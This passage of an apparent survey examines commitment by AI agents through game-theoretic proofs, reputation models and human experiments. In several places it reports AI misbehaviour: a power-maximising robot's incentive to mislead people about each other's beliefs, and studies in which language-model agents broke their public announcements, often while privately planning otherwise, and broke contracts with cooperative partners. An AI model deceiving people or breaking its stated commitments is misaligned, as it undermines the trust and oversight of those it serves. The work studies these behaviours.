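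Such a robot has a reason to bind itself even if the human never learns of it, because binding itself to "always do A" raises X at the start from ½ to 1.

The policy the theorem recommends now depends on which description of π* applies. If π* is the best plan, the theorem implies that the robot should commit to "always do A", which is the wrong policy. If π* is what the robot would actually do, the theorem implies that it should commit to A after button 1 and B after button 2, which is the right policy. Even under the second description, the theorem doesn't hold in general, because the slight reason could just as well favour A after both buttons.

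Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in the conclusion of their 2026 paper that the robot's policy influences its own effective reward, and they connect this with research on "performative" reinforcement learning, where the policy in use changes the rewards. Their Bellman equation for long-term power gives the value of a policy that is already fixed, but it doesn't show that choosing the best next step each time leads to the best policy.

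### Humans who make mistakes

Without the theorem's assumption that the human reasons perfectly, even true information can do harm.

Suppose a human wants to get through a locked door. They can use their own key, which always works, or call the robot, which would come and has a 90% chance of opening the door. The robot has made no commitment, so the human assumes, as in the 2025 model, that it won't help. They choose by that model's softmax rule, with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ).

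With β = 3, the human calls the robot by mistake 4.7% of the time and gets through the door with probability 0.953 + 0.047 × 0.9 = 0.995. If the robot commits to helping, the human learns that calling is almost as good as the key and calls 43% of the time, which lowers their chance of getting through to 0.574 + 0.426 × 0.9 = 0.957.

| β | No commitment | Robot commits to helping | Robot commits to refusing |
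|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

At β = 3, both commitments are worse than making no commitment, so claim 2 fails along with claim 1. The human does best when they think the robot is useless but it helps them anyway. This wouldn't happen to a perfectly rational human, who would use the key in every case.

Information is still valuable if it points to a much better option. In the translation example, with β = 3, committing to translate on request raises the human's overall chance of success from 0.50 to 0.92.

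Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied an agent that shares one reward with a human who makes mistakes. The agent commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and the human sees it and responds. They call a policy dominating if, from every state, committing to it is at least as good as committing to any other. They proved that there may be no dominating policy if the human chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their value, as in the softmax rule, or if the human usually picks the best action but sometimes picks one at random.

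In the locked door example with β = 10, the agent does best at the start by committing to refuse, because the human then almost always uses the key. But once the human has called, the agent does best by helping, so no single policy is best from both states.

This makes the best commitment harder to find. Methods that work backwards from the end, such as backward induction, rely on the best policy from a later state being part of the best policy from the start. Kleine Büning and colleagues offer approximate methods that track the agent's values and the human's separately. In their tests, allowing for the human's mistakes reliably improved the results.

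The problem becomes easy if the human responds perfectly. Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that the agent should then work out the best joint plan and commit to its own half, since the human's best response achieves the value of the whole plan. This is a valid form of claim 3, but the policy differs from Heitzig and Potham's π*. The agent chooses its half of the plan for a human who knows about it, whereas π* is the best policy for a human who doesn't know about the agent's policy.

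The proof also requires the agent and the human to maximise the same total. Heitzig and Potham's robot weighs many goals at once and counts power at every step, while the human wants to reach only one goal. Because their totals differ, the human in the ten-outcome game could gain from a commitment that made the robot worse off.

### Commitment and learning

Kleine Büning and colleagues also considered an agent that has to infer the shared reward from the human's behaviour. In one of their test environments, the human moves a cart through a 7 × 7 maze towards three hidden rewards. The agent can unlock two of the doors around the cart at each step, so each policy it commits to creates a different maze.

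Agents that varied their policy from episode to episode learned the reward much better than agents that watched the human respond repeatedly to one policy. This held both for a human who responded perfectly and for a softmax human with β = 10. An agent that commits to one fixed response for the whole interaction gives up this source of information. It can avoid the loss by committing for one episode at a time, or by committing to a longer policy that includes this variation.

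Heitzig and Potham's robot gives up nothing this way, because it doesn't try to learn the human's goal. But they also suggest a possible middle course, in which the robot starts out ignorant and gradually learns which goals are likely. For that robot, a long and rigid commitment could be harmful.

### More than one human

The theorem covers one human, and the proof relies on this assumption in the step where an informed human can always carry on as before and so do no worse. With two people, one may carry on as before and still do worse because the other has changed their behaviour.

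Suppose two commuters each want to get to work on time. There is a main road and a shortcut that the robot would open, but neither commuter expects it to. The shortcut rejoins the main road at a junction, so traffic on it delays both routes. Each commuter's chance of arriving on time is:

| | Other takes the main road | Other takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the main road | 80% | 40% |
| Takes the shortcut | 100% | 50% |

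Without a commitment, both commuters take the main road, and each arrives on time 80% of the time. If the robot publicly commits to opening the shortcut, each commuter does better by taking it, whatever the other does. Both therefore take it, and each one's chance of arriving on time falls to 50%. Heitzig and Potham's robot adds up the losses of everyone affected. Each person's loss here is 1/X, so the robot's loss rises from 2/0.8² ≈ 3.1 to 2/0.5² = 8.

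The robot could avoid this by committing to keep the shortcut closed. So claim 2 holds in this example, but claim 1 fails even though both people are perfectly rational.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) give their own example in which correct beliefs reduce people's power, though these are two people's beliefs about each other, not about the robot. Each person can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the cooperator succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6.

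A person who expects the other to defect gets ⅓ by cooperating and ⅙ by defecting, so they do best to cooperate. If both wrongly expect the other to defect, both cooperate, and the robot's loss is 2 × 16/9 ≈ 3.6. With correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects, and the loss is 1 + 9 = 10. The robot therefore has an incentive to mislead them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this, and suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and what they do.

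### A version that holds

The sound part of the proof shows that, for one human who meets the theorem's conditions, learning the robot's actual policy can't lower their chance of reaching any goal from any state.

This is enough for a robot that values only the human's present power, so that γ_R = 0. For any policy π, let X̂(π) be the value of X when the human knows π and responds to it as well as possible:

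X̂(π) = Σ (highest chance of reaching g when the robot follows π)^ζ, summed over all goals g.

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest X̂. Then

X without a commitment ≤ X̂(π*) ≤ X̂(π̂)

The first inequality holds because information can't hurt this human, and the second holds by the definition of π̂. So claims 1 and 2 are true for this robot, and claim 3 is true with π̂ in place of π*. In the two-button game, X̂ is 1 for "always do A" and 2 for the labels.

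Heitzig and Potham make essentially this calculation after the theorem in both papers. In their setup, the robot has k buttons and can label each with a complete policy, and the human presses one before the main game begins. If the robot's objective includes only immediate power, the robot looks for the k policies that together best serve the human's goals, assuming the human will press the best button for their goal.

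Suppose there are four goals and two buttons, and each policy can either guarantee one goal or divide its effort between two. If dividing the effort lowers each goal's chance of success to 50%, X is 2 with one goal per button and 4 × 0.5² = 1 with two goals per button. If it lowers each chance only to 90%, X is 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 with two goals per button, so two are better than one.

With many goals and policies, the robot can't try every combination. Heitzig and Potham propose an approximate method modelled on k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups:

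1. Pick k goals at random and assign one to each button.
2. Find the best policy for the goals assigned to each button.
3. Reassign every goal to the button whose policy serves it best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

The result may not be the best possible set of policies, but the robot at least chooses them for a human who will know what each button does.

A robot that values later power can still rely on claim 1 if the human will have the same power at each later step wherever they go. The two-button game meets this condition when the tasks are the only goals, because X is 1 after either button. In other cases the robot has to estimate where an informed human would go and how much power they would have there.

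### A checklist for proofs about commitment

Someone who wants to use a theorem of this kind can check its proof as follows:

1. **Find the policy that it names.** A proof that committing to the uncommitted policy does no harm doesn't show that this is the best policy to commit to.
2. **Check both sides of every comparison.** If the agent makes a different commitment, the human's response changes and so does the agent's own behaviour. Each side has to use the policy that the agent would be following in that case.
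3. **Follow the human through the game.** If an informed human goes to different states, it isn't enough to show that each state is at least as good as before.
4. **See whether the agent's payoff now depends on what it does later.** If so, its best plan may differ from what it would do step by step, and the proof must use one or the other throughout.
5. **Replace the perfect human with one who makes mistakes.** A commitment that makes a slightly worse option look attractive can lower such a person's chance of success.
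6. **Count the people who respond.** With two or more, each person's best behaviour can change because the others have heard the commitment too.
7. **Try the theorem on the smallest example available.** For the 2025 theorem, the two-button game is enough to show that claim 3 is false.

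## Making a commitment understood, believed and kept

Most of the calculations so far assume that the human knows exactly what the agent has committed to, and that the agent can't break the commitment. In practice, the human may find the policy too long to understand, misread the evidence that the agent is bound, or be dealing with an agent that isn't bound.

### Choosing what each button stands for

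A robot that chooses between two actions in each of 1,000 situations needs 1,000 yes-or-no answers to describe its policy, and few people would read them. Heitzig and Potham accept that a robot usually can't communicate every detail, so they use the k labelled buttons from the previous section, each of which stands for a complete policy. A button can also be a spoken command that the robot has promised to respond to in a certain way.

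Their clustering method for choosing the policies is easiest to follow on a small case. Suppose a human wants one of four jobs done this afternoon: the kitchen, the bathroom, the lawn or the flower beds. The robot has two buttons and three kinds of plan:

- It can concentrate on one job, which it then finishes for certain. It also has a 30% chance of finishing the other job in the same place (indoors or in the garden).
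- It can do both jobs in one place, with an 80% chance of finishing each.
- It can do one job indoors and one in the garden, with a 75% chance of finishing each.

The method then runs as follows:

1. The robot picks two goals at random, say the kitchen and the lawn, and gives each its own button.
2. It finds the best policy for each button, which is to concentrate on that one job. X, the sum that measures the human's power, is 1² + 0.3² + 1² + 0.3² = 2.18.
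3. It moves every goal to the button that serves it best. The bathroom joins the kitchen, because that button gives it a 30% chance and the other gives it none. The flower beds join the lawn.
4. It finds the best policy for each pair. Doing both indoor jobs scores 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, and concentrating on one scores 1² + 0.3² = 1.09, so the first button now means "indoors" and the second "garden". X rises to 4 × 0.8² = 2.56.
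5. No goal would do better under the other button, so the method stops.

An unlucky start can lead to a worse result. If the robot starts with the kitchen and the bathroom, neither button gives the garden jobs any chance, so the robot has to place them arbitrarily. If it puts one with each indoor job, the best policy for each button is to do one job in each place. The method stops there, with X = 4 × 0.75² = 2.25. To guard against this, the robot can run the method from several starting points and keep the result with the highest X.

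The human only needs to know which button suits their goal, so the labels "indoors" and "garden" are enough. They would need to know more if they had to do something after pressing the button, such as leave the right door unlocked.

With four buttons, each goal could have its own button, and X would be 4 for a fully rational human. For a human whose mistakes follow the softmax rule with β = 2, going from two buttons to four raises X only from 1.77 to 2.00.

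### When the human might misread the commitment

The order-handling software gets a payoff of 2 without a commitment and 3 if it commits to careful handling, because the customer then places a large order. Suppose the customer learns of the commitment from a notice that is wrong 1% of the time. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that an error rate this small can eliminate the entire gain from committing.

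Suppose the customer expects the software to commit to careful handling. If the notice reads "quick", the customer concludes that it is one of the 1% of notices that are wrong and orders large anyway. The software therefore does better by committing to quick handling, which brings it 4 instead of 3. So careful handling can't be part of an equilibrium in which neither side randomises. In the only such equilibrium, the software handles orders quickly, the customer orders small whatever the notice reads, and the software gets 2.

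Bagwell proved that if the human has a single best response to each commitment, and any notice can appear after any commitment, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as if the human had seen nothing. This holds whether the notice is wrong 1% of the time or one time in a million.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that mixed equilibria preserve the value of commitment. In this game, the software commits to careful handling 99% of the time and to quick handling 1% of the time. A "quick" notice is then equally likely to be true or an error, so the customer is indifferent between a large and a small order and can place a large one 49% of the time. After a "careful" notice, the customer always places a large order. The software gets 2.99 from either commitment, so it gains nothing by changing how often it makes each one.

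| Error rate of the notice | How often the software commits to careful handling | Software gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 2.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.88 |
| 25% | 75% | 2.50 |
| above 25% | never | 2.00 |

Van Damme and Hurkens proved that almost every such game has an equilibrium like this, with a payoff that approaches the full value of commitment as the errors disappear. They also offered a theory of how players choose between equilibria, under which they choose this one. But the equilibrium worth 2 still exists, and so does another mixed one worth 2.01. Oddly, the customer takes the notice seriously only because the software sometimes makes the wrong commitment.

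A designer may be able to avoid the problem by using an alarm that sometimes misses violations but never gives a false alarm. Suppose the alarm never goes off when the software has committed to careful handling, and goes off with probability d when it has committed to quick handling. A customer who hears the alarm knows that the software has committed to quick handling, and orders small. Quick handling then gives the software an expected payoff of 2d + 4(1 − d), which is less than the 3 from careful handling if d is above ½. Careful handling is then an equilibrium without randomising, even if the alarm misses almost half of the violations.

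A check that never passes a violator but sometimes fails an honest agent lacks this advantage. A customer who expects careful handling would attribute every failure to an error in the check, so Bagwell's argument applies again.

### Reputation with short-lived customers

An agent that can't bind itself may get nearly the same benefit from a reputation. Suppose the software serves a long series of customers, each of whom orders once and can see how it handled all the earlier orders. The customers think there is a 1% chance that it is hard-wired to handle every order carefully, but in fact it is free to choose.

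Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found in 1989 that a patient agent in this position gets almost its full commitment value in every equilibrium. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The software can always imitate the hard-wired version by handling every order carefully.
2. A customer orders small only if they think the chance of careful handling is at most ½.
3. If the software then handles the order carefully, Bayes' rule divides the probability that it is hard-wired by the chance the customer gave to careful handling. The probability therefore at least doubles, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%.
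4. Once it is above 50%, every customer orders large. So the software receives at most six small orders, however the customers expect an unbound version to behave.

The software gets 1 from each of those six orders and 3 from every other order. If the six come first, its discounted average is 1 + 2γ⁶. It may have a better policy, but no equilibrium can give it less than it would get by imitation.

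| Customers' initial belief that the software is hard-wired | Most small orders possible | Average if γ = 0.9 | Average if γ = 0.99 | Average if γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 2.06 | 2.88 | 2.99 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1.77 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| one in a million | 19 | 1.27 | 2.65 | 2.96 |

The software can always get at least 2 by handling orders quickly, so imitation isn't worthwhile where the table shows less than 2. The table shows that patience matters more than the initial belief. But that belief can't be zero, because if customers are certain that nobody would build hard-wired software, careful handling doesn't change their minds.

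In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to mixed policies and to customers who see past behaviour imperfectly. But Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that if people see only noisy signs of what the agent did, its reputation is temporary, because they eventually find out that it isn't bound to its policy. A patient agent can still do well before that happens.

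### Why one patient human is harder to convince

The second step of the argument fails if the same human places every order. They may place a small order even if fairly sure the software will be careful this time, because they are thinking about how it will behave later.

Suppose the customer thinks careful handling is 90% likely, so a large order is worth 0.9 to them and a small one 0.1. They also fear that an unbound version of the software would treat a large order as a sign of weakness and give them 0.1 less on every later order. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would then lose 0.1 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 9.9. Even if they think this is only 10% likely, the expected loss of 0.99 exceeds the 0.8 they would gain today, so they order small.

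Careful handling then does little to improve the software's reputation, because the customer already expected it. The customer also never places a large order, and so never sees evidence that the fear is groundless.

Reputation can fail even when the human would benefit from believing the agent. Cripps and Jonathan Thomas showed this in 1997 for games in which both players most prefer the same outcome and the informed player may be hard-wired to play its part in that outcome. If the two are equally patient and the probability of hard-wiring is small, in some equilibria the informed player gets little more than the minimum it can secure.

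Klaus Schmidt identified an important exception in 1993. The agent can still count on its commitment value if its preferred commitment gives the human only the least they can be forced to accept, and if the agent is sufficiently more patient than the human. Such a human has nothing to lose by responding to the commitment. Careful handling doesn't meet Schmidt's condition, because it gives the customer 1, which is more than the ½ they can secure by choosing their order at random. So reputation is more reliable here for an agent whose commitment leaves the human with that minimum than for one whose commitment gives them more.

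### Commitments that depend on each other

If both sides can commit, each may want its commitment to depend on the other's, but two such commitments can easily conflict. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

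Kalai and colleagues avoid the circularity by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of the resulting action. If each shop promises to undercut the price printed in the other's advertisement, both charge $450.

Their second example is a divorce in which each side can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs of the weekly report-writing dilemma, someone whose opponent has hired a flexible lawyer gets:

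| Own choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 |
| No lawyer, aggressive | 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperative | 0 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is the best response, so both sides can cooperate in a single encounter. An agent that commits alone can't achieve this, and trigger policies achieve it only over many rounds.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any two-player game, suitable commitments of this kind can support every pair of average payoffs that gives each side at least what it can guarantee itself. Some of these pairs require a shared random draw. Suppose two parties get 2 each if both fight, but if only one fights, that one gets 10 and the other gets 0. They can average 5 each by flipping a coin to decide who gives way. So that neither has to trust the other's coin, each can secretly pick heads or tails, with one party giving way if the picks match and the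 other if they differ. If either party picks at random, the other can't influence the odds.

The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes will occur. For example, two tough lawyers are also in equilibrium, and each side then gets 1.

Software can implement such a commitment by reading the other side's code. In a design that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, a program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, but an extra blank line in one would make both defect.

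Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 design is less brittle. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, on average after 20 programs. Against this design, a program that always defects gets an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

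*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended these methods to private information. In the paper's example, a country could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors confirm how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover the country's weak point. If the country admits them unconditionally, the rival can exploit that weak point. With a conditional commitment, the country admits them only if the rival has made a matching commitment to an agreed settlement.

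A customer could use the same approach with a sales agent, revealing the most they would pay only if the agent's code shows that it won't use this to raise the price. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that each side can inspect the other's commitments and verify its disclosures. They say current systems can't do this, and they offer their result as an upper limit on what greater transparency could achieve.

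### What the human has to supply

Humans can't hand over their source code, so to take part they have to act through something the agent can inspect, such as a contract, a deposit, a lawyer or a program of their own. They also have to trust that the code they are shown is the code the agent will run.

In Kalai and colleagues' model, a player can choose not to commit and just play the original game, and the other side's commitment can't depend on which action they choose there. This protects the player's privacy, but a conditional commitment must then respond to an honest person who turns up without a lawyer in the same way as to a dishonest one. The honest person gets 0, as the table shows. An agent that uses such commitments with the public could therefore punish people who would have cooperated but couldn't prove it.

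### Language models that announce what they will do

Language-model agents can already state their plans in words, which raises the question of whether they keep to them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested this with groups of five agents that played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. The announcements were free and not binding. When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke their announcements at these rates:

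| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (sharing a restaurant bill equally) | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar (worth visiting only if fewer than half go) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons (overfishing a lake) | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (someone has to forgo a small gain) | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods (paying into a shared pool) | 26% | 20% | 88% |
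| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Across the 18 combinations, the agents broke 49% of their announcements on average. In about four-fifths of these cases, the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement. This share varied widely and was under 5% for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma. The plans are text the models wrote and may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

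The incentives in each game explain part of the pattern. In the weakest link game, an agent does best to make the full effort if it expects the others to, and Claude never broke an announcement there. In the diner's dilemma, each agent gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do, so a promise to order the cheap one is hard to keep.

But broken announcements don't always hurt anyone. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which gave each of them 2.99 on average, compared with 2.00 for the GPT agents. Honesty also doesn't always mean cooperation. Claude's rate of false promises in this game fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, but its payoff stayed at 2.00, the amount each agent gets if everyone orders the expensive dish.

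An agent that believes announcements can lose heavily to agents that don't keep them. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent averaged 0.02 when playing with four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. Llama did slightly worse when it heard all the other agents' announcements before making its own. Shi and colleagues think Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as cheap talk. This explanation doesn't fit all of their data, though, since two Llama agents playing with three GPT agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents did.

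Every agent had instructions to maximise its own outcome, and the only consequence of breaking its word was that the others could trust it less. Shi and colleagues warn against treating the rates as estimates for deployed systems, but the results do show that an agent's announcement alone is weak evidence of what it will do.

### Language models under contract

A contract is a stronger test because both sides have agreed to it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks, with nothing forcing either side to comply. The customer made payments, and the supplier had to deal with changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries.

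They compared the agents with three kinds of ideal contractor:

- A complier does as well as it can for itself within the terms of the contract.
- An exploiter does whatever is best for itself against a complier.
- A conditional complier keeps to the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then protects itself.

The language models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs, and kept breaking them when the contracts became easier to fulfil. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to, or added institutional incentives, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned significantly less.

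Many of the contracts were poor. In one environment with a lot of random variation, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. The agents also left out clauses for unexpected events unless prompted to include them. If a contract doesn't mention spoiled food, for example, the two sides may disagree about whether a delivery that falls short because of spoilage breaks it.

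Sajja and colleagues note that a self-interested agent can have good reason to comply if the two sides will deal with each other again. The condition is similar to the one for trigger policies. Suppose breaking a contract brings a one-time gain of G, and the partner then refuses all further contracts, each of which would have been worth L to the agent. Complying is rational if

G ≤ γL/(1 − γ)

If G is 6 and L is 2, γ has to be at least 0.75. If the partner notices only half of all violations, the right-hand side halves and γ has to be at least 0.86.

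This calculation assumes the partner never mistakes bad luck for a violation. If one delivery in ten falls short by accident, a customer who leaves after the first short delivery has a 65% chance of leaving an honest supplier within ten deliveries. A more forgiving customer keeps honest suppliers for longer but lets dishonest ones cheat more. A clause specifying how much spoilage to expect and how the supplier must document it would help the customer tell honest suppliers from dishonest ones.

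## How people respond to machines that play a fixed policy

In the weekly report-writing dilemma, the agent's best commitment earns it 13/3 (about 4.33) a week against a patient human who works out the best response. In two experiments with the same payoffs, people played for money against programs with fixed policies. Over the whole game, no type of program averaged as much as 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation.

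### Extortion and generosity over sixty rounds

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds each against a program. They paid the students €10 for taking part, plus €0.10 per point. The students knew only that they would face one opponent for many rounds, not that it was a computer.

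Two of the four programs were extortionate. They used zero-determinant policies that keep the program's gain over mutual defection at 3 times the human's gain (strong) or 1.5 times (mild). The two generous programs always cooperated after the human cooperated, and sometimes after the human defected. If the human earned less than 3, a generous program earned even less. Against all four programs, the human would earn the most on average by cooperating in every round.

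| Program | Its payoff if the human always cooperates | What it got | What the human got (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3.73 | 1.92 | 1.3 |
| Mild extortion | 3.31 | 2.08 | 1.7 |
| Mild generosity | 3.00 | 2.35 | 2.6 |
| Strong generosity | 3.00 | 2.37 | 2.8 |

(The human payoffs for the mild programs are calculated from the relation that each program enforces.)

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs refused to cooperate, compared with one in thirty of those facing generous ones.

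Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lowered the program's average payoff by 0.29 and their own by 0.11. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as punishment. They considered whether students just didn't have time to learn that cooperating would raise their own payoffs, but students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complex and offered similar incentives. More than half of the students also reported that a wish for equality had influenced them.

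However, the extortionate programs were harder to learn from. They never cooperated after a round in which both sides had defected, so a student had to cooperate at least once for nothing before seeing any benefit. The strong generous program cooperated after 36% of such rounds. Some of the refusals may therefore have come from students who never discovered the benefit of cooperating.

People also resist extortion by other people. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game than generous ones. Extortion paid off only when the extortioners also received a €10 bonus.

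### When people know it is a program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two strong programs and 256 students at Zhejiang University (*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, 2016). They again paid the students according to their scores. They told half of the students that they were playing a fixed computer program, and the other half only that they had a fixed opponent. Within each half, some played about 60 rounds and others about 500.

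| | About 60 rounds | About 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not told it was a program | generosity earned more | generosity earned more |
| Told it was a program | no significant difference | extortion earned more |

In the group that knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 and the generous program 2.26. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on this group, gives the students' averages as 1.70 against extortion and 2.75 against generosity. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the program averaged 3.13, slightly more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Among students who didn't know and played 500 rounds, cooperation with the extortionate program fell over time.

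Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Another possible explanation is that students who know their opponent is a fixed program also know that holding out won't get them better terms, while students who may be facing a person can hope that it will. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who used a fixed strategy.

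Both explanations are unfavorable to the human. The extortionate program was most successful at exploiting the students who knew the most about it. Even so, its average of 2.94 was well below the 3.73 it would have earned from someone who always cooperated.

### When people know the exact policy

None of these students knew the program's policy, so they had to infer it from its moves. The same was true in the 1970s and early 1980s, when Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play against an experimenter who secretly followed tit for tat or grim trigger. A test of commitment as defined here requires the human to know the policy in advance.

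In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told 100 students and 149 online workers that a computer would play grim trigger. Participants had to pass a quiz on what that meant before they could start. Before every choice, the screen also showed what the computer was about to do.

Each person played 24 repeated dilemmas. In each round, both players earned 75 points if they both cooperated and 30 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator 15. The chance of another round varied from 10% to 70%. With these payoffs, always cooperating is best if that chance is above 50%, and always defecting is best if it is below. Six of the games counted for payment, at one cent per point.

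Only 2 of the students and 1 of the online workers made the best choice every time. In a further group of students who played longer games, 3% did. Duffy and colleagues found two common mistakes:

- About half of the people in the first two groups cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which can't help against grim trigger.
- Many started by cooperating and later defected, apparently because they guessed that the game was about to end. They did this more often as they gained experience, although the chance of another round never changed within a game.

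People responded to the incentives, but imprecisely. As the chance of another round rose from 10% to 70%, the share of students who opened by cooperating rose from 10% to 76%.

These results give a rough estimate of grim trigger's value to the agent. At a 70% chance of another round, two players who always cooperate each expect 250 points per game. A human who always defects expects 190 and leaves the program with 85. If 76% of people always cooperated and the rest always defected, the program would average about 210. It would get 100 from permanent mutual defection, so its gain from grim trigger would be about 110 instead of the theoretical 150. People who defect because they expect the game to end would reduce that gain further.

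Some of the mistakes people make benefit the agent. When the chance of another round was 40%, more than half of the people cooperated in the first round, although they would have earned more by defecting.

### Playing against a language model

These hand-written programs have only a few rules or probabilities. More recent experiments use language models, which can also generate explanations of their planned moves. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people in two British university laboratories each played seven repeated dilemmas. Most knowingly played against GPT-5.2, and the others played against another person.

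Every game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator 0. Participants received £0.08 per point from one randomly chosen game, plus a £5 fee.

Without chat, GPT-5.2 played close to tit for tat, though it had no strictly fixed policy. It cooperated in the first round of almost every game, while people did so in 50% to 65% of games. When cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in 99.6% of cases.

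Anwar and Georgalos see this as exploitation of a benevolent machine, but a human who always defects against tit for tat can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points per game, compared with 150 for cooperating. The model gets 68 instead of 150. Some people may have defected out of caution, since nobody had told them how the model would play. The experiment didn't ask what they expected, so it can't rule this out.

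A conversation before the first round raised the human cooperation rate from 49% to 84%, and talking before every round added less than one percentage point more. The model's nonbinding announcements were enough because cooperation was already an equilibrium at this continuation probability, and the two sides only had to agree on it.

### Whether people are harsher on machines

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes a recurring "machine penalty". People often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, and they are more willing to exploit it and feel less guilty about doing so. But the review finds that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

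Anwar and Georgalos found that cooperation was no lower with the model than with a human when people could talk before every round. It was 85% with the model and 76% with a human, and the difference had almost disappeared by the last three games. They didn't test two humans without chat, so their experiment can't show whether cooperation would have been lower with the model if people couldn't communicate.

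People also respond to how the machine behaves. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024), Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues paired people online with learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when they faced the profit-maximisers than when they faced the imitators. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites a finding that language-model agents overcome the machine penalty by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation in groups depends on how the group behaves, not on whether a partner is labelled human or AI.

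If people judge offers by their fairness, an agent can't assume that they will accept an extortionate offer just because it comes from a machine. The Zhejiang students came to accept one, but only over hundreds of rounds.

### Simulated humans

Some research on humans and AI agents has no human participants. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) pairs programs that maximise expected payoff with simulated "humans", which are programs that follow prospect theory. In that model, people judge outcomes against a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains and overweight small probabilities. Waldner and colleagues describe the result as an early analytical framework, not a prediction of how people and AI will behave.

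An agent could lose heavily by treating such a model's predictions as data about real people. In the audit game, an employee who maximises their expected payoff stops padding claims if the software audits more than 20% of them. A simulated employee with the typical prospect-theory parameters that Waldner and colleagues list, and zero as the reference point, stops at about 4.6%, because it gives so much weight to being caught. If the software relied on this and audited 5% of claims, real employees who maximised their expected payoff would pad every claim. The firm would then lose 4.8 per claim, compared with 0.21 if it audited 21% of them.

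### Estimating the human's response

To work out what a policy is worth against real people, the agent needs an estimate of how they will respond. If it has records of earlier games, it can use the method that Anwar and Georgalos used:

1. List some policies that people might follow, such as "always defect", tit for tat and grim trigger.
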